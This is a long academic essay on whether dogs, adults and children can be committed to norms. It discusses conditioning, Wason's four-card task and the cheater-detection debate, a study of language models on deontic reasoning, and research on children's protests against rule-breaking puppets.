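Alexandra Horowitz used 14 dogs to test whether the guilty look that many owners see in their dogs shows that the dogs know they have done wrong. Each owner forbade the dog a treat and left the room. Then either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. The owner came back, knowing only what the experimenter said had happened, and either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. The dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. Scolding had a stronger effect on the dogs that had obeyed.

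The ethologist Julie Hecht and her colleagues also tested whether owners could notice subtler signs in the way their own dogs greeted them. Owners could not tell from a dog's behaviour alone whether it had eaten food in their absence.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that the guilty look is appeasement by a dog that expects a scolding. This removes the usual evidence that dogs recognise their own mistakes, but it does not prove that they don't, since a dog could know it had broken a rule and show no sign of it. Bilgrami counts accepting criticism as part of having a commitment. Scolded dogs submit just as readily when they never touched the food, so their submission does not show that they accept criticism of what they did.

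### Habits, goals and reasons

An animal can learn from reward in two different ways, and psychologists distinguish them with a test called outcome devaluation. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they fed the rats pellets and made them ill afterwards, so that the rats no longer wanted the pellets. Finally, they gave the lever back but delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing would bring.

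The rats pressed less. To do this, they had to combine two things they had learned, that the lever brought pellets and that pellets were now unpleasant. In a later study by Adams, rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing. Their pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on whether they wanted the pellets.

The formula for the dog and the sausage produces habits. It gives the learner a single number as its estimate of the value of pressing the lever. If the pellets lose their appeal, this estimate stays the same until the rat presses again and gets one. Computer scientists call such a learner model-free. A model-based learner also represents what each action leads to, so it can look ahead and revise its estimate before acting.

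The dogs in the carrot experiment seem to have done something like looking ahead. They had one visit to find out where the woman was visible, so they could not have learned by trial and error which plate was safer. Huber and colleagues admit that previous experience with similar sounds or rooms may have helped them.

A researcher could try outcome devaluation on the obedient dog in the kitchen by making it tired of biscuits and then seeing whether it still left the sausage. If it took the sausage, it had been obeying for the sake of the biscuit. If it left the sausage, it would be keeping to the rule without wanting the reward, but a dog acting from habit would do the same. The test can therefore show a good deal about what guides the dog, but it can't show that the dog is committed to the rule.

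The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that learning of this sort can at least make something an agent. Spam filters and image classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled with the correct answer, and they do not seem to be agents. On his account, reinforcement learning gives rise to goals, unlike learning from labels. This is plausible because a reward depends on what the learner's action brings about, so training selects actions for their effects. In related work that Fleig-Goldstein cites, Butlin argues that model-free reinforcement learning is enough for minimal agency and that model-based learning is enough for acting for a reason. A model-based learner looks ahead and chooses an action because of what it expects the action to bring about.

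If Butlin is right, an animal can act for reasons without any mechanism specialised for norms. A dog that goes to the hidden plate may have a good reason to go there. But reasons of this kind concern how to get something, and having one does not make an animal answerable to the rule it is breaking.

The dog also comes closest to following a norm of rationality when it steals. On Millar's account, anyone who intends an end is committed to the necessary means, and a dog that wants to eat in peace has chosen its means well. It is less clear that the dog has an intention in Millar's sense, which would commit it to those means. A goal and an accurate prediction of what would happen might be enough to explain the theft.

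### The charge that conditioning yields only dispositions

Critics have long complained that neural networks share a fault with behaviourism, because learning by association can produce only dispositions. Fleig-Goldstein considers how this complaint applies to dogs. Each reward or punishment only makes an action more or less likely in certain circumstances. If Bilgrami is right that such dispositions never amount to a commitment, it seems that no amount of training could commit a dog to leaving its owner's food alone.

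The argument assumes that a method which works by changing tendencies can produce only separate tendencies. But in an animal with memory and foresight, training may also change what it attends to and how it deals with a new obstacle. The argument would also count against a child who learned to check and correct her sums through the same praise and frowns. She may have had abilities that dogs lack, but then the argument should rest on the dogs' lack of those abilities rather than on their training by reward, which the child shared.

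Fleig-Goldstein holds that dogs' commitments are real but weak. Some dogs resist considerable temptation, and if they keep resisting as the temptation grows, he counts this as a limited case of meta-reflection, his term for adapting to keep doing one's best when conditions change. He doesn't think it matters that conditioning produced the resistance. He thinks that if dogs are not moral agents, it is because they resist temptation under too narrow a range of conditions. An owner may sensibly reward or punish a dog to change its behaviour, but she should not resent the dog.

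His own framework allows a less generous description. He imagines two people who avoid animal products but would eat meat if they were starving on an island. One thinks this would be wrong, and might hold out if something strengthened her resolve. The other thinks the norm has an exception for survival, so more resolve would change nothing. Similarly, a dog that steals food in the dark may be weakly committed to leaving food alone, or it may be reliably following a different policy of leaving it alone when somebody might interfere. Researchers could test this by training the dog's self-control in other tasks and seeing whether it then left food alone in the dark. The carrot experiment fits the second description better, since the sound of the woman's knife affected where the dogs stole but did not noticeably slow them down.

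### Norms in animal communities

Kristin Andrews, Simon Fitzpatrick and Evan Westra start from norms as they exist in groups. In *The week of animal social norms!*, Andrews introduces two papers. In one, the three and a larger team treat socially maintained patterns of behaviour in a community as the hallmark of a social norm, and explain how to identify these patterns in animals. In the other, the three alone present a "dimensional framework" of the psychological mechanisms and social structures that can support norms in people and other species. On a dimensional account, a species can have some of what supports human norms without all of it. Andrews thinks animals have the right kinds of minds for social norms.

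This makes the trained dog seem more like its owner. The rule about the table lasts because she keeps responding when the dog breaks it, and many human norms depend on similar enforcement. Drivers slow down for speed cameras and speed up again afterwards, but people still recognize a norm against speeding.

But a group can maintain a norm even if some of its members conform only out of fear, so evidence that animals have social norms is not evidence that any particular animal is committed to one. A driver may admit that she deserved a speeding ticket, but she will dispute one issued for a day when her car was in the garage. Horowitz's dogs gave no sign of distinguishing deserved from undeserved punishment.

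## People checking rules in the four-card task

People are usually better than Horowitz's dogs at telling who has broken a rule, but how well they check depends heavily on what the rule is about. Most of the evidence comes from a four-card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Psychologists have since used it to argue about whether human reasoning relies on specialised mechanisms.

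### Letters, numbers and drinkers

*Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes the standard version of the task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing A, B, 2 and 5. The experimenter gives a rule that may be true or false of these four cards: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. The participant has to pick the cards she would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

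She needs to turn over the A, because any number other than 2 on the back would make the rule false. She can ignore the B, since the rule covers only cards with an A. She can also ignore the 2, although many people choose it. Either an A or a B on the back would fit the rule, because other letters can have a 2 as well. She does need to turn over the 5, because an A on the back would make the rule false.

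Psychologists write rules of this form as "if P, then Q". Only a card that combines P with not-Q can break such a rule, so the correct choice is the P card and the not-Q card. More than 80 per cent of participants get this wrong, usually by choosing the A and the 2, or just the A.

In another version, the participant imagines that she is a police officer in a bar. Each card stands for a drinker, with an age on one side and a drink on the other, and the four cards show "beer", "Coke", "24 years" and "16 years". The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. She should turn over the "beer" card to check the drinker's age and the "16 years" card to check the drink. These are again the P card and the not-Q card. She can leave the other two, because the rule doesn't restrict Coke drinkers or 24-year-olds. With standard rules of this kind, more than half of participants choose correctly.

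Rules about what people must or may do are called deontic, and claims about how things are, such as the one about letters and numbers, are descriptive. Familiarity does not seem to be enough to explain the difference, although most people know more about bars than about lettered cards. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2015) describe a problem with the rule that anyone who has a certain invented disease will be forgetful. Diseases and symptoms are familiar, but only 26 per cent of 111 students chose correctly. When the rule was that teenagers who borrow the family car have to fill the tank, 76 per cent did.

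### A mechanism for catching cheats

Leda Cosmides proposed an explanation in *The logic of social exchange* (1989), and she and John Tooby spent the following decades testing it. They define a social exchange as an arrangement in which one party provides a benefit on condition that the other does something in return. A cheat takes the benefit without meeting the condition.

Their evolutionary argument is that people who helped everyone would gradually disappear, because cheats would accept their help, give nothing back and leave more descendants. People who help only those who return the favour can survive among cheats, but only if they can tell who the cheats are. Cosmides and Tooby infer that natural selection gave people a mechanism specialised for detecting cheats. In the bar, it picks out the beer drinker and the 16-year-old because only they might be taking a benefit to which they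 are not entitled, but no similar mechanism helps with the letters and numbers.

If this is right, people should do well even with exchange rules they have never seen. Cosmides invented a tribe in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Some participants read that the men regarded cassava as a desirable aphrodisiac, which made the rule a condition on a benefit. Others read a story in which the same kind of unfamiliar rule described how things were. More than 70 per cent chose correctly in the first case and fewer than 25 per cent in the second. Students did no better on the drinking rule, which they knew well, than on the cassava rule.

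A second group of experiments separated catching cheats from following logic by switching the two halves of the rule. Suppose someone offers, "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $50." P is now handing over the watch and Q is getting the money. Logically, the offer is broken only if someone hands over the watch and gets no money, so the cards to check are still P and not-Q. But anyone who took the $50 or kept their watch might have cheated the person making the offer, so the cards to check for cheats are Q and not-P. About 70 per cent of participants chose these two cards when the rule was a social contract, but almost nobody did when the matching rule was descriptive.

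This is good evidence that the participants were not applying textbook logic to the words in front of them. It is less clear whether they were reasoning badly. Anyone who hears the offer about the watch takes it to mean that people who keep their watches get no money, and on that reading the participants' choice of cards was sensible.

Cosmides and Tooby also looked for deontic rules that people check badly. In one experiment, tribal elders required adolescents to tie a piece of red volcanic rock round one ankle before going out at night. In another condition, adolescents had to do this before taking out the garbage. Both rules gave permission on a condition, but only the first controlled a benefit. Participants chose correctly 80 per cent of the time for the night out and 44 per cent for the garbage. Intentions also mattered. When the exchange rule stayed the same, 68 per cent were correct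 if the person they were checking had a motive to cheat, compared with 27 per cent if she was well meaning but inattentive.

To test whether the skill depends on living in a market economy, Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave exchange problems to the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar chose the cards that could reveal a cheat as often as Harvard students did. They chose the other cards, which could reveal generosity, more often than the students did, but they were still more than twice as likely to choose a card when it could expose a cheat as when it couldn't. The result counts against explanations that depend on shops and contracts, but less against learning in general, since the Shiwiar also exchange favours and presumably learn who returns them.

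Valerie Stone and colleagues tested R.M., a man with damage to parts of the frontal and temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. They gave him problems about exchange rules and about precautions, such as wearing a gas mask when working with toxic gas. People without brain damage got 70 per cent of the exchange problems and 71 per cent of the precaution problems right. R.M. got 70 per cent of the precaution problems right but only 39 per cent of the exchange problems. His gap of 31 points was 2.7 standard deviations larger than the average gap in the comparison group.

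Since the two kinds of problem had the same logical form and were equally hard for other people, R.M.'s difficulty can't have been with conditional reasoning in general. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that different mechanisms handle exchanges and precautions. But he is one patient, and two others with overlapping damage did well on both. It is also unclear what he had lost. In a brain-scan study by Elsa Ermer, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues, reasoning about exchanges, unlike reasoning about precautions, engaged areas that people use to think about other minds. R.M. may therefore have had trouble working out what the people in the stories intended, which would affect much more than catching cheats.

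Evidence about general intelligence is also mixed. Vera Maljkovic found that patients with schizophrenia detected cheats as well as other hospital patients did, although they performed worse on general tests of logic. But when Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 people a set of 70 card problems, general intelligence predicted success on the socially meaningful problems more strongly than on the arbitrary ones. People might still have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats but need general intelligence to understand the story.

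### Learned schemas, relevance and logical form

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed in 1985 that people learn to check rules of this kind. In their account, people encounter many rules from childhood that allow an action only if a condition is met, and a general-purpose learning process extracts what these rules have in common to form a permission schema with four parts. If someone takes the action, she must meet the condition. If she doesn't take it, she need not meet the condition. If she meets the condition, she may take the action, and if she doesn't meet it, she must not.

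Once the rule about beer has activated the schema, the answer follows easily. The first part picks out the beer drinker, and the last picks out the 16-year-old. The other two parts give no reason to check anyone else. Because the schema is abstract, it also works for cassava and tattoos. It probably also works for switched rules, because "if you meet the condition, you may take the benefit" matches the third part, which activates all four parts.

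The volcanic rock results are a bigger problem for the schema. Both versions of the rule fit it equally well, yet nearly twice as many people succeeded when the action was a benefit. The schema also doesn't distinguish deliberate from accidental violations. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that these results eliminate the schema. The results do seem to rule out a schema with exactly these four parts, but people could have learned something more specific. They have plenty of chances to notice that people break rules when they gain by it, and that someone who cheats deliberately is more likely to break a rule again than someone who forgot.

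Cosmides and Tooby reply that such a learner would have acquired the wrong specialisations. Ordinary permission rules are more common than exchanges, and descriptive claims, such as the claim that a casserole will stick to a certain pan, are more common still. If experience built the mechanism, people should be best at the rules they meet most often. This is a fair objection to a learner that only counts how often it meets each kind of rule. A learner that also tracked what it gained by checking might well specialise in detecting cheats, because someone who finds a cheat can avoid him in future. Few people gain much by checking which form goes in which filing cabinet.

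Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people approach the card task by working out what the experimenter means, as they do in any conversation, and choosing whichever cards seem relevant, so the task does not measure reasoning. When the rule is about letters and numbers, people think of the cards it mentions, but when it is about drinking in a bar, the case that matters is obviously an under-age drinker. On their account, a descriptive rule should be just as easy to check as the bar rule if cases of P without Q are simple to imagine and important in the story, and if someone has a natural reason to state the rule.

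They tested this with an imaginary principality, Bagurstan, whose prince boasts that its free market has solved every social problem and that everyone of working age has a job. Participants imagined they were journalists checking whether the claim about jobs was true of four citizens. P without Q is easy to imagine here because it has an ordinary name, "unemployed", and the prince is plainly denying that such people exist. In this condition, 70 per cent chose correctly, compared with only 25 per cent when the prince said instead that people over 65 were without jobs.

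This is close to the success rate for social contracts, though the rule was descriptive and nobody was taking a benefit on false terms. The same approach can make a deontic rule hard. Girotto, Sperber and two colleagues used the rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When participants checked whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed it, 62 per cent chose correctly. When they learned that the rule was no longer in force, and had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose correctly and 71 per cent chose P and Q.

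Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby responded that a general mechanism for understanding people may well guide choices about Bagurstan, but that a more specialised one takes over when it detects a possible cheat. This is consistent with the results, but it makes the card task a poor way to find the specialised mechanism, since people can do just as well without it. Relevance may also explain the volcanic rock result, because adolescents have a reason to sneak out at night without the required ornament, whereas few would sneak out to empty the bins. Sperber and Girotto think that nobody has yet properly tested for a mechanism for detecting cheats, and they do not conclude that people lack one. Their explanation relies on an evolved mechanism for understanding what other people mean, so it does not support general-purpose learning.

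Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped make the idea of mental modules respectable, objected that the two versions pose different logical problems. In the version with letters and numbers, the conditional itself may be false, and participants have to work out what would falsify it. In the bar version, the rule that beer drinkers must be over 18 is taken as given, and the officer has to find anyone violating it. If these are different tasks, a difference in difficulty is unsurprising and doesn't show that the mind treats the two subjects differently.

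Cosmides and Tooby point out that the garbage rule was deontic too. The story took the rule for granted and participants only had to look for violations, yet 56 per cent still failed. So Fodor's point can't explain the whole effect, but it may explain part of it. The 44 per cent success rate is well above the usual 5 to 30 per cent for descriptive rules, though comparing rates across experiments with different stories is risky.

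### Too many possibilities

Cosmides and Tooby also have general reasons for expecting specialised mechanisms, which don't depend on the card results. *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) contains their best-known arguments, one of which concerns the number of possibilities a learner faces. Suppose a learner can do any of 100 things each minute. There are 100 × 100, or 10,000, possible sequences of action over two minutes, a trillion over six minutes, and 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, over an hour, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A learner with no idea which sequences are worth trying would die long before it found a good one. Specialised mechanisms solve this problem by ignoring nearly all of the sequences.

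Cosmides and Tooby's other argument is that a learner couldn't use the same standard of success for everything. Good food provides energy and isn't poisonous, but these are bad criteria for choosing a mate or deciding how much to help a brother. The only thing all adaptive behaviour has in common is that it tended to leave more descendants, and no animal can observe this about its own choices in time to learn from it. They conclude that evolution had to build in a separate standard for each kind of problem.

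One way of combining general and specialised equipment is missing from the argument about success. In the reward formula for the dog and the sausage, r can come from any source. Evolution could make sweetness, warmth and company rewarding and pain unpleasant, while a single learning process works out how to get the rewards and avoid the pain. Animals would then need several inherited sources of reward, but not necessarily a separate way of learning or reasoning for each.

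Combinatorial explosion is a serious problem for a learner that tries everything, but a general-purpose learner can instead extend what worked in one case to similar cases, split a long task into parts and prefer simple solutions. A preference for small weights helped lead the modular addition network to the right function, even though that preference had nothing to do with arithmetic. The argument from combinatorial explosion shows that learning requires some bias, which Buckner's moderate empiricist accepts. Showing that the bias has to be about particular subjects, such as food or cheating, would take a further argument.

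The argument may also rule out abilities that people clearly have. People learn to play chess and fly aircraft, which each offer at least as many possible sequences of action as foraging does, and natural selection cannot have prepared anyone specifically for either. A defender of specialised mechanisms can reply that people combine several old ones to do something new. *The Evolution of the Human Mind* calls it very implausible that what looks like general intelligence is really a large array of specialised skills working together.

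Richard Samuels raised a different objection in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998). People might inherit a good deal of knowledge about particular subjects but apply it using general-purpose processes, much as a reader with ordinary intelligence can use any book in a library. Samuels argues that the general arguments give no reason to prefer many specialised mechanisms to this arrangement. He seems to be right, since a cheat-detecting mechanism and a general reasoner with inherited knowledge about cheats would both avoid most fruitless possibilities and could easily choose the same cards.

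Cosmides and Tooby argue that learning from reward and punishment can't be enough to explain social exchange, because every animal can learn this way yet few exchange favours. That is a good reason to reject a very simple theory based on such learning alone. But people and other primates may also be unusual in how well they remember individuals, foresee the future and understand what others want, and none of these abilities is specific to exchange.

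### Fodor on reasoning that draws on everything

Massive modularity is the thesis that specialised mechanisms make up most or all of the mind, including the parts that reason and decide, and not only the parts that deal with cheats, precautions, faces and language. Fodor thought it was badly wrong, although his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) had introduced many psychologists to modules.

Fodor's modules handle perception and language. They are fast and encapsulated, meaning that they can't use most of what the person knows. He argued that forming and revising beliefs on evidence can't work this way. Suppose a woman's flatmate promised to buy food but came home with none, and she suspects that he kept the money. Her suspicion should take account of a power cut at the supermarket, a bank's computer failure, a strike she heard about on the radio or his known habit of leaving his wallet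 on buses. She couldn't list in advance every fact that might matter, because a fact's relevance to the missing food depends on everything else she believes.

A second difficulty concerns her beliefs taken together. She might explain the missing food and all the other facts by supposing either that he is a thief with a series of elaborate excuses or that he is unlucky. Reasonable people prefer the simpler explanation that requires fewer changes to what they already believe. But how simple an explanation is, and how many changes it requires, depend on a person's beliefs as a whole, so a mechanism with access to only a few of them could not measure either.

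Fodor also asked how a problem gets to the right module. Before a mechanism for detecting cheats can work, something has to recognise that the situation is an exchange. People can recognise exchanges in a conversation, a legal document or a meaningful look between two friends. Whatever recognises them must therefore be able to deal with many kinds of situation besides exchanges, so it seems fairly general.

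Fodor was still not an empiricist. He thought that psychologists had no good theory of how people form beliefs from evidence, and that they could not get one from the usual picture of the mind as a computer. So his argument shows at most that sealed-off modules don't produce rational belief revision on their own, not that general-purpose learning does.

Peter Carruthers, who defends massive modularity in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), replies that modules need not be sealed off in Fodor's sense, since the input that activates a mechanism need not limit the information it can draw on. He also points out that a mechanism may be unable to draw on most of a person's beliefs on any one occasion, even if no particular belief is permanently out of reach. It could use a simple search rule and stop when it found something good enough. The woman thinks of a few possibilities and chooses the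 best of them, without going through everything she knows about supermarkets and buses.

According to Carruthers, Fodor also modelled ordinary thought too closely on science. Scientists find unexpected connections between distant subjects, but over many years and with much help from one another. One person thinking about her flatmate does much less. This is a reasonable point about how well people reason, but Fodor could reply that even everyday thought uses the right distant fact surprisingly often. He could also reply that choosing a good search rule for a new problem may itself require knowing what is relevant.

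H. Clark Barrett deals with the recognition problem by comparing mental mechanisms to enzymes. Thousands of kinds of enzyme encounter the same mix of molecules in a cell, but each acts only on those that fit its shape. Similarly, many mental mechanisms might have access to the same information and each process only the kind that fits it, so no general system would need to sort the problems first. The comparison works well for simple cues such as faces. It is harder to imagine what would correspond to an enzyme's fit in the case of exchanges, since an agreement can take almost any outward form.

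Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) make a more exact proposal in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. They suggest that people's understanding of other minds is like a programming language with special terms for knowing, wanting and thinking. A program in this language can model a person walking through a maze, but the fact that people can't walk through walls comes from outside the language. So a specialised system can use outside knowledge of any kind without containing it. Fodor's difficulty is then to explain how the mind picks out the outside knowledge that each program needs.

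These replies defend massive modularity by weakening the requirements for being a module. A mechanism that can consult any belief is specialised only in what it does with the information. This is still real specialisation, and such a mechanism, unlike a sealed-off one, could pass the test of responding to good and bad reasons. Fodor's argument applies most directly to the norm of changing one's mind on good evidence, because that evidence can come from any subject. A learner who followed the norm only within one subject would meet it by luck, when the evidence happened to come from that subject.

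### Language models and the four cards

Language models have no ancestors who traded food, so testing them is another way to study what produces the difference between the two versions. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 card problems, half with deontic rules and half with descriptive ones. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose exactly the two right cards.

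Every model did better on the deontic rules. With no worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got all of these right and 70 per cent of the descriptive ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had the widest gap, scoring 97.5 and 52.5 per cent. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 17.5 and 12.5 per cent. All the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them. Judging by the best scores, stronger systems may have little trouble with either kind of rule.

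Abe and colleagues also looked at how the models went wrong, by adding "not" to some of the rules. Wason had thought that people choose the A and the 2 because they want to confirm the rule. Jonathan Evans later proposed that they choose the cards that match the words in it. The two explanations predict different choices when the rule is that a card with an A does *not* have a 2 on the back. The 2 could now refute the rule, so the A and the 2 are the correct choice. People still tend to choose them, but apparently because the cards match the words in the rule, not because they could refute it.

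Some models made similar errors. The smaller gpt-oss model chose the card that could reveal a violation only 55 per cent of the time when given deontic rules such as "if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room", but 95 per cent of the time when the rules were of the form "the visitor must not enter". A visitor breaks the second kind of rule by entering, which is the word the rule uses, so at least some of the model's correct answers seem to have come from matching words. The larger gpt-oss model made no errors with either kind of rule.

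The results show that a gap between deontic and descriptive rules can appear in a system that began with no mechanism for detecting cheats. This gap differs somewhat from the one Cosmides and Tooby describe. Nobody gains anything by entering the room when the lamp is on, and another rule requires a guard to unlock a door when it is sunny. On their theory, people should find such rules hard, as they did with the garbage. The models' advantage looks more like what Cheng and Holyoak or Fodor would expect, but a proper comparison would require giving models the same pairs of stories, with and without a benefit and with and without an intention to cheat.

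The models' performance does not show that people learn the skill in the same way, because the models trained on text that people wrote. If evolution made people especially interested in cheats and rule-breakers, that interest will have shaped their writing, and a general-purpose learner could pick up the pattern from it. The training text probably also included discussions of Wason's puzzle, as Abe and colleagues recognise. A model that had read only physics textbooks and still did better on social rules would be much more informative. The existing results weaken the argument that only an inherited mechanism could produce the pattern, but they do not show what produces it in people.

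### Catching rule-breakers and being committed to a norm

The norm in the card task is that anyone testing a general claim, on any subject, should look for cases that could show it to be false. Someone who checks the 16-year-old's glass but ignores the 5 behaves as the norm requires only in the first case, and the switched rules suggest that even there she was probably looking for a cheat. Her success in the bar is therefore poor evidence that she is committed to testing claims in this way.

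Skill at finding under-age drinkers in the card task is not very good evidence of commitment to the drinking rule either. The students in Cosmides's experiments had this skill, but Cosmides and Tooby remark that students regularly break the rule themselves. A person can be quick to notice other people's violations because she wants to punish them, avoid them or join them. Commitment requires her to treat her own violations as errors, and the card task contains only other people's violations.

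Failing the task with letters and numbers doesn't show that a person lacks the commitment. Cosmides and Tooby report that people agree, when asked, that P without Q would break a descriptive rule. They just don't look for that case. Bilgrami distinguishes commitments from dispositions, and these people seem to accept the standard but lack the habit that would help them meet it. A person can have a commitment without the habit if she is ready to correct herself.

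People's responses are revealing when someone explains, after they have made the mistake, why the 5 matters. The logician Johan van Benthem repeats a psychologist's remark that every participant to whom he had explained the solution understood it and agreed that it was correct. But some of Wason's participants turned over the card they had left out, admitted that it made the rule false and still insisted that they had been right not to choose it. Agreeing with an explanation is also fairly easy, so a better test would be to give the same person a new descriptive rule a week later, with different words and no reminder, and see whether she looks for the case that could prove it false.

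## Children acquiring and enforcing norms

In the card task, an experimenter asks people to look for violations, but young children often point out violations without being asked, even before they are much good at answering questions about rules. Developmental psychologists have designed experiments around these protests to find out when children start treating some actions as mistakes. The results have become central to a dispute about whether people inherit mental mechanisms for norms or learn to think about norms from other people.

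### Puppets that play the game wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested two- and three-year-olds. An adult taught each child a simple game with a rule and played it with them. Then a puppet, operated by a second adult, joined in and made a move that broke the rule. In control conditions the puppet made the same move in a context where it broke no rule. According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, the three-year-olds protested against the mistakes in normative language, and to some extent so did the two-year-olds. Typical protests in such experiments are "No, it does not go like this!" and "Must go in there!" A child who simply disliked the move, or enjoyed telling puppets off, would have protested just as much in the control conditions.

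Children of this age can also limit a rule to the place where it applies. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), familiar objects had their ordinary use at one location and a special function in a game at another. Someone then used an object in the ordinary way at one of the two locations. Three-year-olds objected when this happened at the game location, even though they knew the action well.

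In these games an adult had shown the child how to play. Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello tested how much of this help children need. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011), they had adults perform new actions without saying anything like "this is the way it goes". They varied whether the adult was obviously teaching the child, and whether she acted as if the action was familiar or as if she was making it up. Three-year-olds inferred a rule when she acted confidently, as if the action was familiar, whether or not she was teaching. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from a single action even when the adult had done nothing to suggest that there was one. The children then enforced the norm on others, and the researchers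 called them "promiscuous normativists".

The youngest children found to enforce norms so far are 18 months old. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult taught infants a simple game-like action, either as the way "we" do it or as something she liked to do. When a puppet did something else, infants corrected it more often if they had learned the action as a shared one.

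*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that these experiments provide limited evidence about how children come to understand social norms, because the rules that define a game are not social norms. Someone who pushes into a queue breaks a norm but is still queuing, whereas someone who moves a bishop like a rook is no longer playing chess. A child who protests at the puppet may understand what the game is without thinking that anybody ought to play it.

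Outside games, children protest less readily. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* (2021) reports how 46 children aged three to six reacted when an adult ripped a page out of a library book in front of them. Only 16 protested, and half of those just hinted at an objection. Five said outright that the adult had done wrong, all of them in the older half of the group, and three repeated the rule. Of the 30 who said nothing, 17 looked uncomfortable or angry. A four-year-old needs some courage to correct an adult, whereas researchers can make it easy to correct a puppet. In *How to Dax?*, a later study that reused one of the made-up games, children first met a puppet that was trying to draw with a broken pencil. This may have put them at ease, but it may also have taught them that puppets need correcting.

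Protest is nevertheless better evidence of commitment than obedience is. As *The emergence of human prosociality* points out, a child who follows a norm may only want to avoid trouble, while one who enforces an arbitrary norm when she has nothing to gain seems to care about how her group does things. The card task gave one reason for caution, since people can be quick to notice others' violations without minding their own. The library study gives another, because counting only protests would have grouped the 17 uneasy children with those who showed no reaction.

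### Children and unsupported claims

Most of the rules in these experiments are arbitrary, unlike norms of rationality. Paulus and Schmidt's *The early development of the normative mind* lists children's epistemic activities, those concerned with knowledge, among the areas where researchers now look for an early grasp of norms. In a 2009 experiment by Rakoczy and Tomasello, what a speaker said didn't match what an actor did. Three-year-olds criticised the actor for not carrying out the speaker's words if they were an order, but criticised the speaker for getting it wrong if they were a description. The children seem to have understood that a description has to fit the facts.

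However, a claim can be true by luck, and norms of belief also concern evidence. Lucas Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) asked children between three and seven to evaluate people who had or had not checked before making a claim. Older children distinguished the two more clearly. This is closer to the norm of believing things on good evidence, but the children were still judging someone else, and a child can disapprove of other people's unchecked claims while continuing to make her own.

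### Sripada and Stich's norm system

In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed the best-known account of inherited machinery for norms. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which holds whether or not a law backs it and which people obey for its own sake. Their model has two main parts, which they suggest are both innate and specialised for norms.

An acquisition mechanism starts working automatically early in childhood. It identifies behaviour that indicates a norm, such as an adult's approving nod or angry reaction, and infers the norm. In the puppet experiments, it might infer that players of this game push the block with the stick. It passes the inferred norm to an execution mechanism, which stores the norms the child has learned in a database.

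The execution mechanism applies the database to whatever happens next. If the child is playing, it makes her want to push the block with the stick. If the puppet uses its hand, the mechanism detects the violation and makes her want to punish the puppet. The urge to punish works through anger, contempt and disgust, which also have other causes. The child's beliefs and explicit reasoning belong to a partly separate system, so she may feel that the puppet is wrong without being able to explain why.

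Sripada and Stich leave open whether any particular norms are innate. Children learn whether to wear hats in church, but the acquisition mechanism may find some norms easier to learn than others. It may also make children more likely to copy high-status people or the majority.

Four kinds of evidence persuaded them. Every known society has norms, but their content varies greatly. Norms are important because they regulate food, sex and status. Children follow and enforce them early, without lessons. And people comply when they have nothing to gain, for example by tipping at a restaurant they will never return to. In economic experiments, people also pay to punish a selfish player, even when everyone is anonymous and the selfishness cost the punisher nothing.

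Because the norm system is partly separate from explicit belief, people can be motivated by norms that conflict with what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes a man who sincerely endorses feminism but still notices himself monitoring women for breaches of sexist norms and wanting to enforce them. On Sripada and Stich's model, the sexist norms are in his norm database and motivate him for their own sake. On Bilgrami's account of commitment, he is committed to feminism and not to these norms, because he would accept criticism for following them. So even if everyone has a norm system, a person can have a norm stored in it without being committed to that norm.

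### The argument from too little evidence

The four kinds of evidence show that the mechanisms are innate only if children could not have learned the same things in other ways. The poverty of the stimulus argument, which Chomsky's followers use about grammar, is meant to show that they could not have. If a child knows a rule before she has had enough evidence to pick it out by general-purpose learning, something inherited must have narrowed the rules she considered.

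Susan Dwyer argues that children are born with the capacity to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Hitting someone and wearing pyjamas to school are both against the rules, but people regard hitting as more serious and more harmful, and they think it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children show signs of making this distinction between the ages of two and three. Yet parents do not explain it, they punish breaches of both kinds of rule, and they raise children in very different ways.

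In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Prinz accepts this kind of argument for an innate moral capacity but argues that its premise about the evidence is false. Parents punish both moral and conventional violations, but they tend to respond to the moral ones with force and talk of rights, and to the conventional ones with reasoning and talk of social order. Researchers have observed this difference in parents of three-year-olds, and there is similar evidence from Japan and India. Children also get evidence from their peers, who will ridicule a child who comes to school in pyjamas but get angry at one who starts fights.

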